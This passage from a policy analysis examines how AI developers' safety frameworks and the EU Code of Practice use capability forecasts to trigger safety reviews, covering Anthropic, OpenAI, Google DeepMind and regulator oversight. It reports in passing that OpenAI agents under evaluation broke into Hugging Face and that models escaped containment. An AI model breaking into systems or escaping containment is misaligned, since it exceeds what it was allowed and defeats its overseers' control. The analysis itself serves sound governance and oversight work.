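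The policy required Anthropic to make these forecasts, but it did not have to act on any particular forecast. Anthropic noted that it still had to improve the forecasts before it could rely on them to judge risk. They could still have had a large effect, because Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

Suppose staff had forecast a 15% chance that better prompting would take a model over the threshold before the next tests. One manager might have called that "unlikely", and another might have used that word only for chances below 5%. Both would have complied with the policy, but only the second would have adopted stronger safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the decision.

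If a model was just below a threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. This was a sensible use of a forecast, but the officer was not required to do it.

Anthropic used forecasts more directly in its threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. A model would cross the threshold if Anthropic "observed or projected" a roughly thousandfold increase, within a year, in the effective compute of the world's most capable model. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had been growing 35 times a year, including a factor of three for improvements made after training. Two years of growth at that rate would be 35², or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

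A projection alone could therefore have required the company to adopt much stronger security, meant to stop governments from stealing its model weights. This makes the clause a forecast trigger, though an incomplete one. It specifies the event, the one-year period and the action, but not who makes the projection, how often they revise it, or how confident they must be.

Anthropic could also weaken its safeguards on the basis of a forecast. A footnote allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival had passed a threshold, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

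### Risk Reports

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced the testing schedule with Risk Reports. Every three to six months, the company publishes a report describing its models' risks and explaining whether the models' benefits justify those risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide how it affects development and release. Risk Reports are therefore safety reviews scheduled by calendar, regardless of capability forecasts.

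Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires the company to publish an extra analysis between reports when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The company must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It may make that determination some time after the model acquires the relevant ability.

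Anthropic doesn't attach a number to "significantly", whereas the old policy specified a fourfold increase in effective compute. The change gives the company more discretion, although the old figure was less precise than it appeared, because Anthropic had described how to measure effective compute as an open research question.

A Risk Report may describe the company's models as they were 30 days before publication, and the next report may not appear for another six months, so the public could be relying on information about seven months old. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of about 3.4 in seven months. The extra analyses should cover the largest jumps, but several smaller improvements might not trigger one.

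The reports contain little forecasting. They must outline Anthropic's plans for monitoring and reducing risks, but they no longer have to include predictions of how models will perform in the next round of tests. Future capabilities come up mainly when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that competitors' models would be dangerous anyway. It must then compare its current and future models with theirs.

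The threshold for automated AI research still allows for a forecast. Under Anthropic's July version, one way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as before. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it observed over at least three generations of models before AI gave such help. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, in a way that would probably lead to even faster progress.

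In Anthropic's example, compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in an ordinary year, which together give ninefold growth. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Doubling progress is a stricter test than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice as much research doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

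Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and acknowledged that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July revision, the threshold would not be met if a chip shortage halved the rate of progress and AI systems doing research then doubled it, because the overall rate would be unchanged. Anthropic excludes this case because progress might continue at a steady rate instead of accelerating. But the company would already depend heavily on AI to do its research, and its rate of progress could double when the shortage ended.

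In November, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based partly on expectations about future models. This is the closest example of a company acting on a forecast clause, but the practical consequences are unclear. The July policy requires an outside review when a Risk Report both covers a model over the threshold and leaves out important information. Anthropic's announcement concerned the whole company rather than a particular model, so a company could announce a crossing without having any model subject to the review requirement.

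### The dropped pledge to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Under version 2.2 of the policy, it would pause training if a new model was as capable as an existing model that needed stronger security and that security wasn't ready. Version 3.0 removed this commitment.

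Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore gave up the pledge partly because of a forecast, and it published no probability for that forecast either.

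The new policy still includes a narrower promise to delay development. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model over the AI research threshold and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop such a model. The delay lasts only until the company has made a strong safety case or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case that its risks are under control. That delay would last until Anthropic's own protections were at least as good.

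These conditions depend on forecasts about rivals, whose unreleased models Anthropic can't examine. Suppose it has four serious competitors, each with an independent 10% chance of developing such a model within six months. The chance that none of them does is 0.9⁴, or 66%, which is too low to count as clear evidence. For Anthropic to be 90% sure that none will, each rival's chance would have to be below about 2.6%. The rivals use similar methods, so their chances are probably correlated, which makes the requirement somewhat easier to meet.

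The news site Transformer headlined its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. It is doubtful that Anthropic had to go so far, because the old footnote about reckless rivals already allowed the company to relax its safeguards in the situation that version 3.0 describes, provided that a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and used this exception when needed.

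The new policy also reverses the effect of uncertainty. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to adopt stronger safeguards if it couldn't show that a model was below a threshold. Now the promised delay applies only if the company has strong evidence about its competitors, so it can continue if it lacks that evidence. If several developers adopted the same rule and each thought the others were close behind, none of them would have to stop.

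In Anthropic's defence, a promise it expected to break would have given the public false reassurance. Anthropic has since clarified that it may pause in other circumstances. The July version says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, which leaves the decision entirely to the company.

Anthropic's argument is fairly persuasive against long pauses but much weaker against forecast triggers for safety reviews. A 90-day review can run alongside training and reduces a company's lead only slightly unless the reviewers find a serious problem. Anthropic could therefore promise to start a review when a forecast reaches a stated probability, without also promising to stop if its rivals continue.

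### Forecasts in OpenAI's framework

Forecasting was one of the main aims of OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, summarises it in the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* as a plan to "track, evaluate, forecast, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. The framework set separate thresholds for releasing a model and for training it further, which the commentary *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* welcomed. An internal Safety Advisory Group would send its reports to the company's leaders and the board at the same time, and the leaders would make the decisions.

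The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Before releasing a model at the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework still uses forecasts for the Critical level, requiring extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach it.

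This clause is more useful than a rule about release because it takes effect before a dangerous capability appears. But it doesn't require anyone to produce a forecast and, like the 2023 clause on security, it doesn't specify a probability or a time period.

OpenAI uses two indicators for AI self-improvement. The leading indicator, as OpenAI calls it, is an AI agent that is better at research than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is making a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before the lagging indicator confirmed the change. The leading indicator could come sooner, but it isn't a forecast, because OpenAI would still have to observe it in an existing system.

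OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement gives the company time to prepare for the "Critical" level. A model reaches High when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. OpenAI says that by then it must have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical. Because High is a precursor test, its value depends on the gap between the two levels.

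OpenAI's leaders may reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. The framework also lets the company reduce its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

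### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to apply these rules to an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. The company was also dealing with a separate incident from July, in which OpenAI agents in a security evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By then, OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Constantin (2026)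 reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also revising the Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring would add about 20% to its computing costs.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that its Astra model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The post also set out the safeguards required for models with such abilities. OpenAI began a limited release two days later.

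The August decision was mainly a precaution about an existing model. OpenAI was unsure what Astra could do, and more tests could resolve that uncertainty. Someone forecasting whether a future model would reach Critical by November would have faced a different uncertainty, because the model might not have existed yet.

OpenAI's August assessment was partly a forecast, since Astra was still in development and could have improved with more training. In September, OpenAI said it had judged in August that Astra "might reach" the Critical level, which fits the framework's forecast clause. But "cannot rule out", "may meet" and "might reach" could all describe probabilities anywhere from 2% to 60%. Without a number, readers can't tell from the September result whether OpenAI's August judgment was well calibrated.

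The case fits a practice that OpenAI describes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The company says it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It considers the results of a single round of testing a lower bound on what a model can do, because later users may get more out of it. This precaution has much the same effect as a very low trigger probability, except that it applies only after the company has a model to test.

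OpenAI gained 25 days by acting before it was sure. A rule based on 90-day forecasts might have started a review around 9 May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, if forecasters had predicted the danger. There is little reason to assume they would have, since the AI Security Institute failed to predict Astra's success on its simulated network.

OpenAI also avoided the full halt that its framework prescribes for Critical models. The halt ends once the company has specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI had done so by the time it announced that Astra was Critical. OpenAI may simply have used the extra time well. But a company that decides both when a model is Critical and which safeguards are sufficient can always avoid a halt, for example by delaying the announcement until its new safeguards are ready.

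### Reviews at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a system that doesn't need forecasts. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. It tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour during internal use, and adds protection against misuse when it releases the model to outside customers.

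The main advantage is that a review takes place even if every forecaster thinks the model is harmless. Staff also have little room to argue about whether one is due, since it is obvious when employees or customers are given access to a model. The disadvantage is that reviewers see a model only when colleagues want to start using it. If they find that it needs four months of security work, the company must choose between delaying and accepting the risk, a choice that a forecast could have helped it avoid. The Hugging Face attack began during an evaluation, so a review that takes place only between stages might not have prevented it.

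OpenAI could combine the two approaches by using forecasts to decide when to start preparing for each review. If forecasters gave a 10% chance that the next model would be Critical, engineers could begin the security work before training was complete. The review would take place even if the forecasters were wrong.

OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies adopt shared thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal, the company suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to determine when a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI has not decided where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check.

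Perplexity is another way of expressing a model's loss:

perplexity = e^L

Here L is the average loss per token (a word or part of a word). A model with a loss of 2.0 has a perplexity of about 7.4, and one with a loss of 1.9 has a perplexity of about 6.7. Since scaling laws predict loss fairly well, a developer could estimate before training whether its next model would cross a perplexity threshold. This makes perplexity suitable for a forecast trigger, but it is a poor guide to any particular dangerous ability. Training by trial and reward could make a model much better at hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

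### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind builds its forecasts into its tests. Its framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without more protection. In the February 2025 version, the company also described "alert thresholds" for identifying models that may reach a critical level before the next round of testing. If a model reaches one, the company examines how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan.

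To set an alert threshold, someone has to predict how much models will improve between tests. For a capability measure that doubles at a steady rate, the calculation is

alert threshold = critical level ÷ 2^(time between tests ÷ doubling time)

The table applies this to a critical level of 40 hours, which comes from the invented rule, not from Google DeepMind.

| Time between tests | Alert threshold at 131 days per doubling | Alert threshold at 89 days per doubling |
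|---|---|---|
| Three months | 25 hours | 20 hours |
| Six months | 15 hours | 10 hours |

If testers set the alert threshold at 25 hours and the doubling time then fell to 89 days, a model that scored just below it could exceed 40 hours before the next test. The company would need to recalculate the threshold whenever its estimate of the rate of progress changed, and set it lower to allow for errors in the tests.

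Once a company has set an alert threshold, staff can compare it with a test result instead of debating a probability. But the forecast behind the threshold is easy to overlook. Anthropic abandoned its sixfold buffer because it couldn't make this kind of forecast confidently. Google DeepMind could make its forecasts visible by publishing the rate of progress it assumed when setting each alert threshold, so that outsiders could compare that rate with later results.

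Google DeepMind also leaves itself considerable freedom. Its own committees approve the response plan, and in 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

### How the rules compare

The details of forecast clauses could matter outside the companies too. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper notes that new laws increasingly include the frameworks in their reporting requirements. A vague forecast clause commits a company to little in a voluntary policy, but regulators may ask what it means once the policy is part of the company's legal duties. The EU Code of Practice also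 asks for estimates of when models will reach new risk tiers.

The table compares the main rules by what starts them and how easily the company can depart from them.

| Developer and version | What starts the action | Role of forecasts | Action | Freedom to depart from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of other improvements | Required but informal; a projection could also cross the AI research threshold | Full assessment, then stronger safeguards if the company can't show that the model is below the threshold | Could lower safeguards if a rival posed a serious risk |
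| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Three to six months since the last Risk Report, or a significantly riskier model | An expected doubling of progress can meet the AI research threshold | Risk Report or extra analysis; outside review in some cases | Delays development only under stated conditions about rivals |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Evidence that a model has reached High or Critical | A forecast of Critical requires extra safeguards, with no stated probability | Safeguards before release, or a halt at Critical until OpenAI specifies suitable ones | Leaders can reject advice; safeguards can fall if a rival's are weaker |
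| OpenAI, stage reviews (2026) | A proposed move to internal or external deployment | None needed | Safety review before the next stage | OpenAI runs the reviews itself |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | A test result at an alert threshold | Expected progress between tests determines the safety margin | Closer assessment and a response plan | Company committees decide; adoption may depend on rivals |

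## Forecast duties in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models carry "systemic risk", roughly the large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause. The Act states these duties broadly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details how companies can meet them. One of the Code's measures requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that passes the next danger level they have defined.

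### A voluntary code backed by law

Companies choose whether to sign the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the forecast duties. Meta is not on the list.

The Commission has confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. However, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who drafted the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory can withdraw at any time, but it would still have to satisfy the Act. The Act requires these companies to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't mention capability timelines, so a company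 that complied by another route could probably avoid making the estimate.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Companies risk fines for incorrect or misleading answers, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

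The Act itself contains one small forecast duty. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that level. Under the Code, the company then has four weeks to confirm its safety framework. A prediction can therefore start these deadlines before the model exists. But developers plan their computing budgets months ahead, so training compute is much easier to predict than a model's capabilities in hacking or biology.

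### From danger levels to dates

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires each signatory to set thresholds, called "systemic risk tiers", for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. The signatory must define the tiers by what a model can do, but may add other criteria, such as estimates of harm. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The eight-hour hacking measure in METR's example framework would qualify for any company whose models still fell short of it.

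The company chooses the tiers. It has to justify them to the AI Office, but it could still set the next tier so high that the expected date of reaching it is always far off.

Measure 1.1 requires the company to forecast, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. Unreleased models count, because the measure covers any model the company will "have". The forecast may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

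The choice between a range and a distribution matters a lot for a forecast trigger. Take the earlier example of a company with a 15-hour time horizon, which expected to reach 40 hours in 185 days, probably within a factor of two either way. As a distribution, this could read:

| Chance of having passed 40 hours | Time from now |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 74 days |
| 50% | 185 days |
| 90% | About 464 days |

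This table shows that the chance within 90 days is above 10%. The Code would also let the same company write "in roughly two to fifteen months", but a reader couldn't tell from that whether the chance within 90 days was 3% or 30%. Nobody could score the forecast properly either, because the company wouldn't have said how likely the date is to fall inside the range.

Measure 3.5 covers the evidence for the estimate. Signatories must monitor their models after release to check whether the risks are still acceptable, but they have a weaker duty to gather information for their timelines, which requires only "best efforts". Released models are an incomplete but useful guide to the next one. If customers with their own tools get much better hacking results than the company's testers did, the company's starting point is too low and its forecast date is probably too late.

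Signatories must also gather information that doesn't depend on any one model. The examples in Measure 3.1 include expert panels and forecasts of trends in compute use and algorithmic efficiency. The Code doesn't prescribe a method for turning this information into a forecast date, so a company could extend a trend, survey its staff or do both.

When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, the Code also requires it to leave a safety margin that accounts for possible improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If a company had set an alert threshold of 15 hours, as in the previous section, and its past tests had proved too low by a factor of 1.5, it should lower the threshold to 10 hours. The clause refers to risk assessments and doesn't mention timeline estimates, but a company whose forecast dates have repeatedly been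 too late would find it hard to defend a narrow margin.

### From the estimate to a review

A rule with a forecast trigger must also specify what action the trigger sets off, and the Code has two levels of assessment. Measure 1.2 requires "lighter-touch" tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points that the company sets in advance. The suggested trigger points, none of which is a forecast, include elapsed time, training compute, stages of development and wider access for users.

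The second level is a full assessment, which is a safety review in the sense used here. The company identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they aren't. It must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the EU market, and another when it has reason to think that its earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must usually also do one every six months. Results from the lighter tests, monitoring and serious incidents can all lead to a full assessment sooner. The Code lists the monitoring that informs the timeline estimate among these triggers, but not the estimate itself.

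Measure 4.2 is the closest thing in the Code to a forecast trigger, because a prediction alone can be enough to require a review. A company may proceed with a model only if the risks are acceptable. If it is "reasonably foreseeable" that they will soon stop being acceptable, then before proceeding the company must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model if necessary, and repeat its risk identification, risk analysis and decision on whether the risks are acceptable.

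The measure sets no probability threshold and doesn't define "soon". One company's lawyers might consider a catastrophe reasonably foreseeable if it had a 5% chance of happening within a year, while another's might do so only if it was more likely than not within a month. Both could defend their reading, at least until the AI Office or a court settles the meaning.

The timeline estimate also doesn't match Measure 4.2, because it predicts when a model will reach a tier, not whether the risk will be unacceptable. A company that expected to reach its next cyber tier in three months could argue that the risk would remain acceptable because of the safeguards it planned to add. That argument would be good if engineers had nearly finished the safeguards, but poor if they hadn't started. The company's framework has to outline the safeguards needed once a model reaches each tier, but the Code doesn't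 require the company to have them ready by the forecast date.

Measure 1.3 requires a company to reassess its framework at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or earlier if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework has become or will become inadequate. Such grounds include a model that is "likely to develop" materially different capabilities. The assessment must also consider how the company expects to develop its models over the following 12 months. These forward-looking duties are sensible, but they lead to a review of the framework and not directly to a review of a model.

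If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in the year between scheduled reassessments. A company whose model has a 5-hour time horizon could therefore have one with a 40-hour horizon before its next reassessment. Signatories' general duty to keep the information in their frameworks up to date may require earlier revisions, but the Code does not list events that would make a timeline estimate out of date.

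The next table compares the Code with the six parts of the invented 40-hour rule.

| Part of a forecast trigger | What the Code provides | What a company can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Measurable tiers, at least one of them not yet reached | Where to put the tiers |
| Forecast question | When the company will have a model above the highest tier reached | Whether to give a range or probabilities |
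| Forecasting method | An explanation of assumptions and uncertainties | Which method to use |
| Trigger level | Risk that is reasonably foreseeable to become unacceptable soon | What probability and period this means |
| Update rule | Reassessment at least every 12 months, and information kept up to date | Which new evidence requires a new estimate |
| Action and owner | Another round of risk assessment, with responsibilities assigned inside the company | Whether the timeline estimate alone starts it |

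The Code thus requires signatories with systemic-risk models to make forecasts, but it has no rule tying a review to a forecast. Suppose the company in the example put its 15% chance of a crossing within 90 days in its framework. The invented rule would require it to open a review within five working days. The Code would require it to explain the figure and give the AI Office the updated framework within five business days of approving it, but the company would need to start a review only if it also foresaw an unacceptable risk.

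There are good reasons for leaving the number out. Every company sets its own tiers, so a 10% trigger could be far too cautious for a modest tier and far too lax for an extreme one. A fixed trigger would also give companies an incentive to forecast just below it. And forecasters have a poor record of predicting when AI capabilities will arrive, so tying a legal duty to one figure is risky. The Code could still require each company to choose and justify its own trigger, much as companies already have to justify their tiers.

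A signatory could add the missing rule today. The list of trigger points for lighter tests is open, so a company could include a forecast of 5%. For the full assessment, it could use the report it must give the AI Office on each model, which has to set out the foreseeable conditions under which the company's safety case would no longer hold. If its safety case depended on the next tier being at least six months away, the company could list a forecast of 10% within 90 days as one of those conditions. Once the forecast reached that level, the company would have to update its report and repeat the full assessment. The trigger would be enforceable through the company's own documents, but a company has little reason to volunteer for it if its rivals don't.

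### The proposal to pool forecasts

The companies that have signed the Code meet the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes forecasting as a key topic of the Taskforce's third meeting, on 27 March 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute presented, and participants discussed whether companies could make forecasts twice a year for an organiser to pool anonymously. They also raised questions about timing and compliance.

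Under the Code, a company's estimates may already take into account forecasts and surveys produced with other companies. These joint forecasts and surveys can't replace the company's own estimate, because each company must estimate when it will itself have a more dangerous model.

Pooling would help a company notice that its forecast was unusual. If most developers expected to reach a certain level of hacking ability within a year and one expected it to take five, that company would have a reason to check its assumptions. Anonymity might also make the forecasts more honest. A company that gives an early date under its own name may draw attention from regulators, alarm customers, or reveal something about its unreleased models to rivals.

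The companies would first need to forecast the same event, because one developer's second cyber tier may be another's third, and an average of dates for different events would mean very little. They could all forecast when their models would first pass a shared test, such as METR's eight-hour hacking challenges, and then convert that date to their own tiers. Agreeing on this would take some work.

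Even with a common question, the pooled figure could hide what a regulator most needs to know. Imagine six companies that give the following chances of passing a shared threshold within 90 days: 2%, 3%, 5%, 8%, 12% and 40%. The median is 6.5%. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one company passed the threshold would be

1 − (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.88 × 0.60) ≈ 56%

The outcomes are probably correlated, so the true figure would be lower, though it can't be below 40% if the last company's estimate for itself is right. An organiser should therefore publish the estimated chance that at least one company passes the threshold, as well as the median. The AI Office could identify the company at 40% from its framework if the company had written down a probability.

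Twice-yearly forecasts would be too infrequent to run a 90-day trigger by themselves. The pooled forecast would be more useful as a check on each company's own monthly figure. It could also build a record of each company's accuracy, but only if the organiser kept that company's answers under a confidential label and scored them separately. If the answers were fully anonymous, a company that was consistently wrong would not have to learn how its accuracy compared with the others'.

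### What the AI Office has done since

The Taskforce met again on 17 July. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* mentions no decision on forecasts. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* adds only that the meeting closed with an update on "ongoing initiatives", which could include the pooling idea.

The AI Office explained how companies can meet their monitoring duties with data on how people use their models. Measure 3.5 also covers information for timeline estimates, so the same data could improve the forecasts. For instance, a sudden rise in the number of users who get past a model's refusals would be relevant both to the model's present risk and to how soon the company should expect a higher tier.

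The meeting also covered clauses, like those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, that let a company relax its safeguards because of a dangerous competitor. The AI Office told the companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the office also set strict requirements for evidence and procedure, but hasn't yet chosen a method for judging whether a rival's model is less safe. A company that wanted to rely on a forecast about a rival, as Anthropic's older clause allowed, would presumably find that even harder to justify.

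The AI Office's first formal requests for information covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, among other subjects. The office later sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (November 2026) reports that independent scientists contributed questions to these later requests. The questions were urgent, but they concerned past events. The companies had to describe every such incident and explain what they had changed as a result.

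To check forecasts, the AI Office could record each date a company gives and compare it with what happens. It already receives companies' frameworks without redactions, along with a log of every change. In a July 2025 statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chapter's chairs warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following developments in the most advanced AI. They recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with strong technical records. Without such staff, the AI Office would find it difficult to tell whether a company had estimated a date carefully or chosen one that suited it.

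The AI Office could also define "reasonably foreseeable" and "soon" in guidance, without rewriting the Code. It has promised to review the Code at least every two years. The first review should therefore come by about July 2027, and the Office could propose a trigger rule then. But it would have to invite the companies to sign the new version, and they could refuse.

### What outsiders can see

The public has no right to the timeline estimates. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI outlined in July how its safety work aligns with the Code. Such a document doesn't have to include timeline estimates, and a company that publishes none may still have given them to the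 AI Office.

A company can be more candid about an unreleased model if its forecast is kept secret from rivals. But secrecy also means that outside forecasters can't point out bad assumptions, and customers can't see that a company expected a danger it later called a surprise. A reasonable compromise would be for the company to publish each forecast a year later, along with what had happened in the meantime.

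The main American state laws on advanced AI require less forecasting than the Code does. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to review it at least once a year. They must also send the state government summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. The law doesn't require them to estimate when a model will cross a threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators revised to follow California's law closely, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. A developer that operates in both the EU and these states may therefore have to give EU regulators an estimated date that it doesn't have to give state regulators.

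## Who makes, revises and overrides the forecast

In the 40-hour rule example, the forecast rises from 7% in April to 12% in May, and the head of safety has to open a review. The rule would be a weak safeguard if the same person had chosen the forecasters, could ask them to reconsider the 12%, ran the review and could cancel it. A company can give these jobs to different people, and whom it chooses may matter as much as the trigger level.

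### Four roles

Forecasters estimate the probability. For each revision, an approver then checks whether the forecasters answered the agreed question, used the agreed method and saw all the evidence the rule requires. An approver who could also reject a number for being too high would be another forecaster. Once the forecast reaches the trigger level, reviewers carry out the safety review. Someone may also have the power to override the rule by cancelling a review that the forecast requires or ordering one that it doesn't.

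| Candidate | Access to information | Skill | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | The best, including unfinished training runs | Know the models well but may have little practice at forecasting | Low, because a review delays their own work | Days |
| Board or trust | Mostly what managers send them | Broad judgment, often without technical knowledge | Depends on who appoints the members and whether they hold shares | Weeks |
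| Outside forecasters | Mostly public | The best forecasting records | High, unless they want the company's next contract | Days for a standing panel |
| Evaluator working inside the company | Close to that of staff, within agreed limits | Good at testing models, with little record in forecasting | Fairly high, but the company controls access | Days or weeks |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Often short of technical staff | Independent of the company, though perhaps not of politicians | Often months |

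Company staff and outside forecasters have opposite strengths, which is a good reason to put both on the panel. An evaluator working inside the company is well placed to approve revisions because they can find out whether managers withheld a test result from the panel. Staff have to do much of the review because they know the model best, but an outside reviewer can publish an opinion on their work. A board, a trust or a regulator is well suited to deciding on overrides. These bodies are slow, but that does little harm if the rule works without them in ordinary cases.

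Separating the four roles means that more people see confidential results and every handover takes time. A small developer may also struggle to fill all four.

Under Anthropic's July policy, one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, holds several of these jobs. The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions about models and settles how to interpret unclear passages. The officer and the chief executive also approve each Risk Report. The board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can elect some of Anthropic's directors. The board and the Trust must also approve the Risk Report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would be dangerous anyway. This extra requirement is sensible because managers under commercial pressure will find that argument especially tempting.

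In April 2026 the Trust also gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers, according to the company's version history. None of the reviewing organisation, the people doing the review or their managers can have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

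The Trust can order a review without waiting for a test result or a forecast. This helps protect against a forecast that is too low, but the trustees have to notice the danger themselves, and the policy requires only "regular" briefings. Anthropic also doesn't yet require the outside review to finish before the board and the Trust consider the report.

An early review shows how much access outsiders may get. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research. It reports that METR staff saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, read a draft internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR posted the review on 8 May, over two months after Anthropic's report. That pace may be acceptable for a report that appears twice a year, but it would use up most of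 the 90-day window in the 40-hour rule.

### Incentives to distort the forecast

A developer gains from a low forecast because it avoids the cost of a review. Scoring the company's forecasters for accuracy does surprisingly little to change this. If the true probability is p and they report q, their expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

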